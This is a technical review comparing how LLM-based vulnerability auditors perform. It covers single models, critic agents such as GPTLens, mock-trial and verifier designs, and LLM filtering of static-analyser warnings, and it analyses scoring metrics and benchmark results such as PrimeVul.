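# Large language models as vulnerability auditors: critic agents, mock trials, debate and cascades compared

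## What the auditor is asked to do and how its answers are scored

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break its security. Each publicly known vulnerability has a numbered record, a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and researchers sort flaws into categories called CWEs (Common Weakness Enumeration), such as "out-of-bounds read". People have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code, by feeding programs odd inputs until something crashes, and by running static analysers, which check code against rules without executing it. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also take source code and produce a plain-language answer about whether it contains a vulnerability.

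A single query to one model misses many vulnerabilities and raises many false alarms. Since 2023, researchers have tried to improve on this by splitting the work among several *agents*. An agent is one LLM call, or a series of calls, with a role set by its prompt. Several agents may run on the same model, called the *backbone*. The *auditor* proposes possible vulnerabilities. The simplest arrangement adds a *critic*, which scores, rejects or confirms each proposal. In a *mock trial*, one agent accuses the code, another defends it and a jury agent decides. In a *peer discussion*, agents of equal standing answer each other's arguments and try to agree. A *confidence-gated cascade* runs methods from cheapest to most expensive and stops once a method's confidence in its answer is high enough. In a *filter cascade*, each check drops the code it judges safe and passes suspected code to the next.

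All of these compete with a single model, so the single model's task and its scores come first.

### A flaw and its fix

This C function looks up an entry in a table of 256 entries, numbered 0 to 255:

```c
int read_entry(struct table *t, int id) {
    if (id > 255)
        return -1;
    return t->entries[id];
}
```

The function refuses numbers above 255 but lets negative numbers through, and C does not check array positions by itself. Entry −5 is whatever happens to sit in memory just before the table. If `id` comes from a file that a stranger supplies, the stranger chooses what the program reads. The fix changes one line:

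```c
    if (id < 0 || id > 255)
```

The example follows the pattern of a real repair in gpac, a multimedia package, which Liu and Gao (2026) use in *Trusting the Tool*. CVE-2021-37687 came from the same failure to check for negative positions, which let an attacker read arbitrary data. An auditor should flag such a function before the repair and pass it after.

### One function or a whole program

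Most tests in this field give the model a single function and ask whether it is vulnerable. This keeps experiments simple and inexpensive, but a function on its own may not contain enough information to decide. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VulAgent*, describe an example with three functions. The first rejects any input longer than 256 characters and passes the rest to the second. The second passes it to the third, which copies it into a buffer without checking its length. An auditor who sees only the third function has good reason to flag it, but one who sees all three can find the length check and dismiss the concern. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, concede that judging a function alone "may be asking an impossible question", for humans as well as models.

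Finding flaws in a repository, the full collection of a program's files, is a different job because nobody tells the agent which code to suspect. It searches the files, follows calls from one function to another, and often builds an input that proves a flaw is real. Agents now do this well. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on real software, dates the first agents that could find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities without human help to October 2025 at the latest. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention.

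When an agent is tested on real software, a maintainer can check every report it delivers, so researchers can measure what share of the reports is real. But nobody has a full list of the software's flaws, so researchers cannot measure what share of them the agent found. Function-level tests are still used partly because their makers do have such a list.

Some tests fall in between. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) links functions from 879 CVEs to the changes that introduced and fixed each flaw. Agents that could fetch surrounding code told vulnerable from safe versions better than plain LLMs did, though inconsistently. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) reports a much wider gap on access-control flaws in web applications, where a user can reach someone else's data. Claude Code, Anthropic's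 coding agent, flagged 91.9% of vulnerable versions and 12.3% of fixed ones. Single models shown isolated C functions do far worse, but the flaws and programming languages also differ, so the extra context may not explain the whole difference.

### The baseline and its two failures

The single-model baseline is one prompt. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) uses a typical one, which tells the model to act as a security analyst, gives it the function's text, and requires a first line reading "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable", followed by a short justification. Many baselines also ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, a technique known as chain of thought.

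Such a baseline can miss flaws or raise false alarms, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Liu and Gao gave 187 vulnerable functions and their 187 fixed versions to two configurations of a DeepSeek model. Without built-in reasoning, the model found only 45% of the vulnerable versions. With reasoning, it found 78% but cleared only 36% of the fixed ones. Overall accuracy barely differed, at roughly 59% without reasoning and 57% with it, because reasoning made the model more likely to flag both vulnerable and fixed functions.

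### Precision, recall and F1

Four counts underlie the usual scores. True positives (TP) are vulnerable functions that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are vulnerable functions that it passes. False positives (FP) are safe functions that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are safe functions that it passes. Then:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real vulnerabilities found
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reports that are real
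- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe code wrongly flagged
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

F1 is the most common headline metric, but it can make a detector with no skill look useful, a weakness that matters for almost every result in this literature. If half the samples in a test set are vulnerable and a detector flags all of them, safe ones included, its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. Its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. An F1 in the sixties on a balanced set is therefore no evidence of skill. Wang and colleagues report the false positive rate beside F1 for this reason.

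### Scoring pairs

A stricter test gives the detector both versions of a function, before and after the fix, one at a time. Ding and colleagues introduced names for the four things that can happen:

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-C (pairwise correct) | flagged | passed | 2 |
| P-V (both flagged) | flagged | flagged | 1 |
| P-B (both passed) | passed | passed | 1 |
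| P-R (pairwise reversed) | passed | flagged | 0 |

Treat the four as shares of all pairs, so that they add up to 100%. Each pair holds two functions, so accuracy is half of (2 × P-C + P-V + P-B). Since P-V + P-B equals 100% − P-C − P-R, this simplifies to

accuracy = 50% + (P-C − P-R) / 2

The pairwise score, or VPS, is P-C − P-R. On a paired test, it also equals recall minus the false positive rate, because recall is P-C + P-V and the false positive rate is P-V + P-R. A detector with a VPS of zero therefore flags vulnerable and fixed code equally often.

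A detector that flips a fair coin for each function flags the vulnerable version and passes the fixed one in 25% of pairs, and does the reverse in another 25%. P-C and P-R are therefore both 25%, VPS is zero and accuracy is 50%. Cichoń and Dmitruk generalise this to a detector that flags each function with probability *p*, regardless of the code. Its P-C and P-R both equal *p*(1 − *p*), so its VPS is zero for every *p*.

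The coin's 25% is higher than the P-C of 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested on a pool of 1,000 pairs. The comparison is a little unfair, because real models tend to give both versions the same answer, which lowers P-C and P-R together. P-C should therefore be read alongside P-R. On those pairs Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has a higher P-C than Claude Opus 4.8 (20.7% against 17.7%), but it also reverses 11.2% of pairs, against 1.9% for Opus, and Opus has a much higher VPS.

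The identities are also useful for checking published tables. Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, ran a step-by-step prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4o and got a P-C of 9.20%, a P-V of 9.89%, a P-B of 74.26% and a P-R of 6.67%. These figures give a recall of 19.1%, a false positive rate of 16.6% and an accuracy of 51.3%. Wang and colleagues list the same baseline with the same P-C and P-R, but with a false positive rate of 30.8%. The two false positive rates can't both be right, and the four outcomes support the lower one.

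### PrimeVul

Most of these systems are tested on the same paired dataset, PrimeVul, a set of C and C++ functions that Ding and colleagues built because they distrusted the existing datasets. Earlier datasets started from commits (recorded code changes) that fixed a vulnerability, and labelled every function they changed as vulnerable. Developers often tidy up other code in the same commit, so many labels were wrong. The team checked samples of 50 functions labelled vulnerable, or relied on earlier checks of the same kind, and found that the automatic labels were right 25% to 60% of the time, depending on the dataset.

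PrimeVul merges four of those datasets and relabels them under two narrower rules. One rule accepts a function as vulnerable if it is the only function that a security fix changed. The other accepts it if the description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function, or names its file and the fix changed no other function in that file. Manual checks put the accuracy of the two rules at 86% and 92%. PrimeVul also strips out spacing and removes duplicates so that no copy of a training function appears in the test set. It splits commits by date, using the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing. It contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. These precautions greatly affected scores. StarCoder2, a code model trained on one of the older datasets, had an F1 of 68.26% on that dataset and 3.09% on PrimeVul.

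To build the paired part of their dataset, Ding and colleagues matched vulnerable functions with their fixed versions and kept only pairs that share at least 80% of their text. The original test set had 564 pairs. The current release has 435, and later papers mostly use the smaller set.

Pairs of this kind are hard because nearly everything a model might react to, such as risky function names or pointer arithmetic, appears in both versions. Even the dangerous line is often the same. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, marked the exploitable statements in 200 of the vulnerable functions and found that in 113 of them the fix left every such statement untouched. The fix typically adds a check before the dangerous line, as in the table lookup, and the model has to notice the check and work out that it is enough.

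Some of the difficulty surely comes from the test itself. Some labels are wrong, and some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so nobody should expect a model to score 100%. Cichoń and Dmitruk also had no human score on the same pairs to compare with the models' scores. The test scores only the labels, so a model gets credit for flagging the right function even if its reason is wrong.

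### How single models do

In the first GPT-4 result, from 2024, the model used step-by-step reasoning and got both versions right in 73 of the 564 pairs (12.94%). Widyasari and colleagues quote the figure as 12.4%, and others have repeated that number. GPT-4 flagged both versions in 54.26% of pairs and got both wrong in 8.33%, for an accuracy of 52.3%. GPT-4o instead passed both versions in about three quarters of pairs, but its accuracy was nearly the same.

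Later models also often give both versions the same verdict, but they differ in which verdict they favor. *TREAT* (October 2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions as vulnerable in 72.4% of PrimeVul pairs, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed both in 81.3%.

The most recent scores for leading commercial models come from Cichoń and Dmitruk (September 2026). They drew 200 PrimeVul pairs, asked each model about each function three times and took the majority verdict. The accuracy column is calculated from VPS using the identity derived earlier.

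| Model | P-C | P-R | VPS | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 18% | 4% | 14 | 57% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 4% | 14 | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 11% | 6 | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 4% | 5 | 52.5% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 1% | 7 | 53.5% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 10% | −3 | 48.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7% | 1% | 5 | 52.5% | 43% |

VPS sometimes differs from P-C minus P-R by a point because of rounding. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on P-C is about ±5 points, so the ranking in the middle of the table is unreliable. GPT-5.2 has the best F1 but one of the worst P-C scores. Its F1 is almost exactly what a detector would get by flagging every function, and it flagged 88% of functions in the larger pool of 1,000 pairs.

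PrimeVul's released configuration cuts answers off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), but this limit does not seem to be the only reason older results look bad. When Cichoń and Dmitruk tested GPT-5.2 at that limit, it often ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. On 90 pairs, a limit 32 times higher raised P-C only from 6.7% to 8.9%, which is within noise.

Other tests found similar results. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested eight models, plus fifteen versions with extra training, on 834 samples from the Linux kernel, and the best detection score was 52.1%. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) asked three open models released in 2026 for a direct yes or no on PrimeVul. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 53%, even though the models also received background on the surrounding module and a static analyser's findings.

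Lbath and Amini also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the same models' internal activations while the models processed the same prompt. The probe reached 59% to 60%, so the models seem to register more than their verdicts reflect. However, the probe may only be learning to recognise the checks that fixes add. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pool, the fixed version is the longer one in 87.5% of pairs, and their own probe did little better than chance on pairs where the fix removed code.

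The systems that combine several agents have reported P-C scores of 18.6% (VulTrial, a mock trial) and 26.6% (VulAgent, which tests each suspicion against the rest of the program), both with GPT-4o. SBVUL, a two-stage agent that can search the repository, reached 42% on 200 of the pairs with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5.

### What happens when most code is safe

Paired tests are half vulnerable by construction. Real code is mostly safe, and this changes precision drastically. Let π be the share of functions that are vulnerable, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Out of every *N* functions the detector raises πR*N* true alarms and (1 − π)F*N* false ones, so

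precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Equivalently, the ratio of true to false alarms is π/(1 − π) multiplied by R/F. The detector controls only R/F.

PrimeVul's full test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions, a ratio of about 1 to 36, which gives a rough idea of a realistic base rate. GPT-4's 2024 result corresponds to a recall of 67.2% and a false positive rate of 62.6%. Its precision was 51.8% on the balanced pairs but would be 2.9% at a ratio of 1 to 36, compared with 2.7% for flagging every function.

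That estimate is too harsh in one respect, because a freshly fixed function is harder to recognize as safe than ordinary safe code. *TREAT* also tested unpaired PrimeVul functions, on which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 69.5% accuracy and an F1 of 73.7%. If that test set was balanced, these figures imply a recall of about 86% and a false positive rate of about 47%. With one vulnerable function for every 36 safe ones, precision would still be about 5%, or roughly twenty reports to read for each real flaw.

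At that base rate, a detector with 80% recall needs a false positive rate of no more than 2.2% for at least half its reports to be real. To account for this, Ding and colleagues proposed measuring the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when its false positive rate is held to 0.5% or less. CodeBERT, a small older model that they trained on PrimeVul, missed 88.8%. It would catch about 78 of the 695 vulnerable functions and raise up to 126 false alarms, for a precision of at least 38%.

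## GPTLens: an auditor proposes and a critic ranks

*Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents GPTLens, an early system that pairs auditors with a critic to audit smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and usually holds or moves cryptocurrency. Its developers normally cannot edit it after release, so a flaw that an audit misses stays there for anyone to exploit.

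### More answers, more false alarms

An LLM draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. At a higher temperature, any single answer is less reliable, but a large batch is more likely to contain a correct one. Hu and colleagues cite Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. With 100 attempts per task, its chance of producing at least one correct answer was about 13 percentage points higher at temperature 0.8 than at 0.2.

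That comparison only works if something can pick out the correct attempt. Tests can do this for a short program, but somebody has to read every entry in a list of suspected flaws. Suppose each claim is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then *k* claims include at least one right one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, but on average *k*(1 − *p*) of them are wrong. If *p* is 20%, going from one claim to six raises the chance of at least one right claim from 20% to 74% and the average number of false alarms from 0.8 to 4.8. Claims from the same model are not really independent, so the actual gain is smaller.

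False alarms were already the main complaint about LLM auditors. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 test by David and colleagues in which GPT-4 audited 52 projects that attackers had robbed. It found 32 of 73 vulnerabilities and raised 740 false alarms, a precision of about 4%.

Some of these alarms are mistakes. In one contract GPT-4 reported a re-entrancy flaw, in which an outside contract calls back in before the first contract has updated its records and so gets paid twice. But the call it flagged was `Transfer`, which in that code only writes a log entry. Other alarms are true but unimportant. GPT-4 correctly reported that the owner of another contract could set anyone's balance, but the CVE for that contract concerns a worse flaw, a function that let anyone become the owner. Hu and colleagues therefore wanted a checker that assesses how serious a flaw is as well as whether it exists.

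### Propose, then score

GPTLens has two stages, and the same model can act as both auditor and critic. In the first stage, *n* auditors read the contract independently at temperature 0.7. Each is told to report up to *m* of the most severe vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit for gain, with its reasoning and the code of the function concerned. The prompt does not list flaw types, so an auditor can describe a problem that has no standard name.

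In the second stage, a single critic scores all the auditors' claims so that the scores are comparable. It runs at temperature 0, and its prompt casts it as a "meticulous and harsh critic" and asks for scores on correctness, severity and profitability, with an explanation. GPTLens then sorts the claims by score and reports the top *k*. The paper calls the two stages adversarial, but they are not a debate because the auditors never see the criticism.

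Hu and colleagues argue that a model can catch its own mistakes because judging is easier than auditing. An auditor has to search a whole contract for anything that might be wrong, while the critic assesses one specific claim about one function. Hu and colleagues also compare the design to generative adversarial networks, in which a simple model that tells real data from fakes can train a sophisticated one that produces the fakes. This analogy is weak because the judge in such a network learns from labelled examples, and the GPTLens critic has no such training.

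The first argument is more plausible, but it depends on what the critic has to judge. Picking the best of three claims is probably easier than finding a flaw. But deciding whether one function is safe is the PrimeVul task, on which single models barely beat random guessing. The critic is also given only the auditor's claim and the function's code, so if a check in another function makes the code safe, the critic can't find it.

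### Three claims about one contract

CVE-2018-19830 concerns a token contract with a misnamed constructor. In older versions of Solidity, the usual language for smart contracts, the constructor is the function that shares the contract's name. It runs once, at release, to set the owner and the total supply. Here the two names differed, so the function became an ordinary one that anybody could call at any time. Hu and colleagues gave the contract to one auditor, which made three claims:

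| Function | Claim | Correctness | Severity | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `approve` | race condition | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| `transferFrom` | race condition | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the misnamed constructor | "unexpected behaviour" | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The `approve` function lets a token holder authorise someone else to spend up to a set amount. If the holder lowers the limit from 100 to 50, a quick spender might use the old 100 before the change and then the new 50. The critic found that this function refuses to replace one non-zero limit with another, so the holder has to set it to zero in between. The claim about `transferFrom` requires an attacker to change the limit during a transfer. The critic rejected it because the Ethereum blockchain runs transactions one at a time.

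The auditor's label for the constructor did not match the CVE's "constructor typo", but the function and the explanation were right, and Hu and colleagues counted the finding as correct. The critic agreed that anyone could reset the owner and the supply. It probably could not check part of this argument, which depends on the contract's name, because its prompt supplies only the auditors' output, not the whole contract.

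### Thirteen contracts

Hu and colleagues tested 13 contracts, each with one flaw recorded as a CVE, and ran every setting three times on GPT-4. Each trial produced at most one final claim, which counted as a success only if the function, the flaw and the reasoning all matched the CVE report. To measure what the critic contributes, they also replaced it with a random choice among the claims and with an oracle that picks the right claim whenever the list contains it.

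| Setting | Successful trials (of 39) | Contracts with at least one success (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, one claim | 13 (33.3%) | 5 (38.5%) |
| One auditor, three claims, random pick | 7 (17.9%) | 6 (46.2%) |
| One auditor, three claims, critic | 18 (46.2%) | 10 (76.9%) |
| One auditor, three claims, oracle | 25 (64.1%) | 10 (76.9%) |
| Two auditors, three claims each, critic | 23 (59.0%) | 9 (69.2%) |
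| Two auditors, three claims each, oracle | 29 (74.4%) | 10 (76.9%) |

The paper's introduction summarizes these results as a rise from 38.5% to 76.9% of contracts and from 33.3% to 59.0% of trials. But the 76.9% comes from one auditor with a critic, and the 59.0% from two auditors with a critic, a setting that succeeded on only 69.2% of contracts. The 33.3% baseline is also slightly wrong, because its counts for the individual contracts add up to 12 successes, not 13, which would make it 30.8%.

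The system succeeds when an auditor proposes the right claim and the critic ranks it first. The oracle's score measures how often an auditor did the first. If the critic and the oracle chose from the same lists, which is consistent with the counts, the critic ranked the right claim first in 18 of the 25 cases where it was listed (72%) with one auditor, and in 23 of 29 (79%) with two. Random choice did so in 7 of 25, so the critic clearly helped. It could not help on three contracts, because no auditor proposed the right flaw in any trial.

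The critic also made the result worse in one case. On CVE-2018-13836, a single auditor making one claim found the vulnerability in two of three trials. With two auditors, the correct claim was again on the list in two trials, but the critic ranked another claim above it both times.

The test used only thirteen contracts, and three trials on the same contract are not three independent tests. Two auditors and a critic did better than a single auditor on five contracts, worse on one and equally well on seven. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 22% of the time.

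### What happens on safe code

A bigger limitation is that every contract in the test was vulnerable. The critic only had to rank claims, and GPTLens reports the top claim however low its scores are. On a safe contract, it would raise a false alarm unless the auditors proposed nothing. The low scores for the two race conditions suggest that a minimum score might fix this, but the experiment did not include one. Widyasari and colleagues later ran GPTLens on PrimeVul, where a system must also recognize fixed functions as safe.

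Ince, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Model usage in Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, gave GPTLens a harder test. They ran it with GPT-4o on 609 vulnerable smart contracts and scored eight flaw types separately. Most of the contracts lack any given type, so false alarms count against it. GPTLens caught every re-entrancy flaw, but only 20% of its re-entrancy reports were real. Its accuracy of 62% implies that it flagged nearly half of all the contracts for re-entrancy, though only about a tenth of them had the flaw. Hu and colleagues had used re-entrancy as their example of the critic at work.

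GPTLens had a recall of only 2% for integer overflow and 1% for reliance on timestamps. This is partly by design, since the auditor prompt asks for only a few of the most severe flaws. Ince and colleagues therefore also tried a version whose prompt listed the flaw types. For one type, a risky way of checking who is calling the contract, recall rose from 40% to 93% but precision fell from 55% to 14%. The critic was meant to remove this trade-off. Slither, a free static analyser, had lower recall on re-entrancy (86%) than GPTLens but much better precision (55%), and it took about half a second per contract, while GPTLens took 21 seconds.

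Hu and others from the same group have since tried voting in place of a critic. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner*, fine-tuned five small open models (trained them further on labelled contracts) and had them vote on claims. They tested on 108 contracts with CVEs, so every contract was again vulnerable. The best vote put the right function and flaw first 40% of the time, against 39% for the best single fine-tuned model. Nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning, which had raised that model's score from 6% to 39%.

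### A critic for explanations only

iAudit, which Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Fine-tuning and LLM-based Agents for Intuitive Smart Contract Auditing with Justifications*, describe, does face safe code, but its critic has no say in the verdict. A fine-tuned version of the open model CodeLlama-13b, the Detector, answers five differently worded prompts about a function, and the majority decides whether it is vulnerable. A second fine-tuned model, the Reasoner, then writes ten explanations for whatever the Detector decided.

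The other two agents, both running on the open model Mixtral 8x7B, choose among those explanations. The Ranker picks the best one or merges several, following ten rules such as rejecting any explanation that mentions code the function does not contain. The Critic then agrees, tells the Ranker to choose again, or asks it to merge explanations. The loop runs for at most five rounds. In the paper's example, the Ranker first picks explanation 1 with a confidence of 9 out of 10, the Critic objects, and the Ranker switches to explanation 3 with a confidence of 10. Unlike the GPTLens auditors, the Ranker receives the criticism and can respond to it.

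On 709 test functions, about half of them vulnerable, the Detector had an F1 of 91.2%. GPT-4 flagged every function, which gives an F1 of 68.1% on that mix. None of the Detector's lead is due to the Ranker and Critic, and little is due to the vote, because the five prompts scored between 89.9% and 91.0% on their own. Ma and colleagues took vulnerable functions from professional audit reports and used a GPT-4-based procedure to decide which other functions were safe. This dataset may have helped the Detector, because the vulnerable functions are longer, with a median of 49.5 lines against 35.5, and a trained model can partly separate the two groups by recognising longer and more complex code.

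Any contribution from iAudit's Ranker and Critic should appear in its explanations. These matched the true cause 38% of the time, against 24% for GPT-4's own explanations, with GPT-4 judging both. But the fine-tuned Reasoner wrote iAudit's explanations, and Ma and colleagues did not test picking one of the ten at random, a comparison that GPTLens includes. The results therefore don't show how much the debate between Ranker and Critic adds.

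### Letting the second agent decide

In other designs, the second agent can overturn the first agent's verdict. Saju, Muhtadi and Azim (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Based Approaches for Code Vulnerability Detection*, paired a detector with a validator that looks for unsupported assumptions in the detector's reasoning and corrects the answer. Using the same very small model, Llama 3.2-3B, they compared this pair with retrieval, which adds relevant passages from the public CWE catalogue to the prompt, and with fine-tuning.

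| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Detector and validator | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Retrieval | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The validator improved both precision and recall, whereas a critic that only removes claims cannot improve recall. The validator came last among the three methods, but it needs neither training nor a database.

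These numbers are weak evidence of how well the model finds vulnerabilities, however, because its task is to judge whether a code change fixes one. The prompt contains the function before and after the change, the developer's commit message and, where there is one, the CVE number. It also tells the model to check whether the message mentions words like "buffer overflow" or "CVE". Such a message can give the answer away, and an auditor looking for unknown flaws would not have it.

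The test set also looks smaller than the 1,000 samples across five CWE categories that Saju and colleagues report. The pair's precision, recall and accuracy in every category are what 10 vulnerable and 10 safe samples would give, for instance a recall of 7/10, a precision of 7/9 and an accuracy of 15/20. The other methods' scores fit samples of about the same size. If the total was near 100, the gaps between the three improved methods are within noise, and the pair's lead over the base model is only about two standard errors.

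Wang (2026), in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (a different project from VulAgent), ran a cleaner test of a verifier. Three DeepSeek-V3 experts examine a function in parallel, one for structure, one for known security patterns and one for edge cases. A verifier using the much smaller Qwen3-8B then reads the code and all three reports and gives the final answer. The verifier runs on a local graphics card, so it adds no API cost.

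The test used 262 functions from Juliet, a suite of artificial C and C++ programs that the US standards agency NIST publishes for testing analysers. Of these, 132 were vulnerable and 130 were repaired versions. The accuracy column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck (static analyser) | 50.4% | 100% | 100% | 67.0% | 50.4% |
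| One expert | 55.5% | 100% | 81.5% | 71.4% | 59.5% |
| Three experts | 52.6% | 100% | 91.5% | 68.9% | 54.6% |
| Three experts and verifier | 62.9% | 100% | 60.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% |

The full system reached an F1 of 77.2%, compared with 71.4% for a single expert. Flagging every function, as Cppcheck did, gives an F1 of 67.0% on this set, slightly more than the 66.7% it would give on an evenly balanced set. The single expert improved on that baseline by 4.4 points and the full system by 10.2, but the full system still flagged 60% of the repaired functions.

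Wang also reports that the verifier raised precision by 10.3 points over three experts without a verifier. Those three did worse than a single expert because the majority flagged even more safe code, and the gain over the single expert is 7.4 points. Wang did not test one expert with a verifier, which would have cost about a third as much in API fees, so the paper has no evidence that the two additional experts improved the verdict.

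The verifier removed 41 of the experts' 119 false alarms and dismissed none of the 132 real flaws. Most of the alarms it removed involved a visible repair. After its review, only 1 of 9 repaired null-pointer functions was still flagged, but all 7 repaired use-after-free functions were, where the program had used memory it had already released. Juliet's functions come almost entirely in pairs, so the full system's VPS is about 40, against 6 for Qwen3-8B alone on PrimeVul. The verifier had three reports to help it, but Juliet was probably also a much easier test, because its textbook examples are about 38 lines long and have no surrounding program.

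### Filtering the alarms of static analysers

The auditor can also be a static analyser, with an LLM critic reviewing its long list of warnings, most of which are false positives. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) studies this arrangement in detail, comparing three general-purpose coding agents, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each run with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat. The main test set is the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java web programs, of which 1,415 contain a real flaw and 1,325 do not.

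For 98.3% of the safe programs, at least one of four static analysers raised a false alarm. SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 cut this share to 6.3%, and the same model with a single prompt cut it to 23.0%. The agent also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it examined, or 22%. These rates imply that about 93% of the remaining reports would be real, up from roughly half.

The 22% is an average over very different flaw types. The agent dismissed 1.1% of SQL injections, in which an attacker's input ends up as part of a database command, but 77% of weak encryption cases and 84.5% of weak hashing cases. Tracing input through code leads to a definite answer, but judging an algorithm too weak takes outside knowledge. The agent often dismissed warnings about weak algorithms as mere advice on good practice.

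The abstract also reports that agents recognised up to 93.3% of false alarms in real Java projects, a result from OpenHands on GPT-5 with a sample of 50 warnings. Based on the published percentages, it recognised 28 of 30 false alarms but wrongly dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. OpenHands on Claude Sonnet 4 recognised only 21 of 31 false alarms but dismissed just 2 of 19 real flaws, a result most security teams would probably prefer. *QASecClaw* (2026), which also filters static analysers' warnings, keeps every warning in a batch if the model call fails or returns unreadable output, so these errors don't cause it to lose real flaws.

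A third test in *Sifting the Noise* bears most directly on what a critic needs. It used 50 warnings about C and C++ projects, on code from 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. SWE-agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed one of the 28 correct warnings. A single prompt recognised 8 of the false alarms, and still 8 when it included exactly the files the agent had opened. When the agent could not move between files, its accuracy dropped from 96% to 44%, largely because it could no longer reach a verdict.

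So the benefit came from looking things up step by step, which the GPTLens critic cannot do. The result is weaker evidence of security judgement. When the researchers limited the agent to one turn, it got 14 cases wrong that it had previously got right, and 12 of them were warnings about an unused variable. Checking those warnings requires searching for a later use of the variable, not understanding attacks.

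More freedom did not help every model. DeepSeek Chat failed to dismiss 11.2% of the OWASP false alarms with a single prompt and 13.1% with SWE-agent. The researchers examined 145 safe programs that the single prompt had cleared and the agent had flagged. In many of them, the agent had stopped checking the static analyser's warning and started looking for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much or missing cookie settings. It would then keep the flag on a program with a harmless database query because of a problem the analyser had never reported.

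## VulTrial: a mock trial with prosecutor, defence, moderator and jury

VulTrial, which Widyasari and colleagues released in May 2025, has one agent defend the code against the auditor's accusations and another make the final decision. In GPTLens, the critic makes that decision and no agent defends the code. Later systems tested on PrimeVul often use VulTrial as their main baseline.

### Four roles and a verdict rule

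The four agents run one after another on the same backbone model at temperature 0. Each receives the text of one function and the earlier agents' outputs, and returns structured data that a program can pass along.

The *security researcher* is the auditor and acts as prosecutor. Its prompt asks for all potential vulnerabilities in the code, with a name, a reason and a likely impact for each. The *code author* acts as the defence and must answer every item with either a "refutation" or a "mitigation", which concedes the problem and proposes a repair. The *moderator* then writes a neutral summary of each side. Widyasari and colleagues compare the moderator to a judge, but it is closer to a court clerk because it makes no rulings.

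The *review board* is the jury. It reads the code, both sides' arguments and the summaries. For each item on the list it gives a decision (valid, partially valid or invalid), a severity (none, low, medium or high), a recommended action such as "fix immediately" or "monitor", and an explanation.

VulTrial applies a fixed rule to these answers, flagging the function if the board finds at least one item valid, of high severity and in need of an immediate fix. Widyasari and colleagues chose a strict rule to reduce false alarms, but users more worried about missed flaws can relax it. The rule conflates whether a flaw exists with how severe it is. PrimeVul counts a function as vulnerable however mild its flaw, so VulTrial scores a miss if the board agrees that a flaw is real but rates its severity as medium.

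The first three agents can repeat their exchange before the board decides, each reading what the others wrote in the previous round. With *k* rounds, VulTrial makes 3*k* + 1 calls per function. The main experiment uses one round, or four calls, so the researcher does not reply to the author.

Widyasari and colleagues support the design by citing research on how adversarial procedure reduces wrongful convictions and how juries restrain excessive punishment. This is a weak argument for software. VulTrial's agents all run on the same model and read the same function, whereas the two sides in a court bring different evidence and knowledge. If GPT-4o cannot tell that a new length check is sufficient, casting it as the defence does not teach it this. The roles may still help modestly, because a typical auditor prompt never makes the model argue that the code is safe. In a PrimeVul pair, the fix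 is usually an added check, and the defence role calls for pointing it out.

### One function on trial

The paper's worked example is CVE-2021-37687, the missing check for negative positions mentioned earlier. The flaw was in TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine learning models on small devices. An attacker could exploit it by supplying a specially made model.

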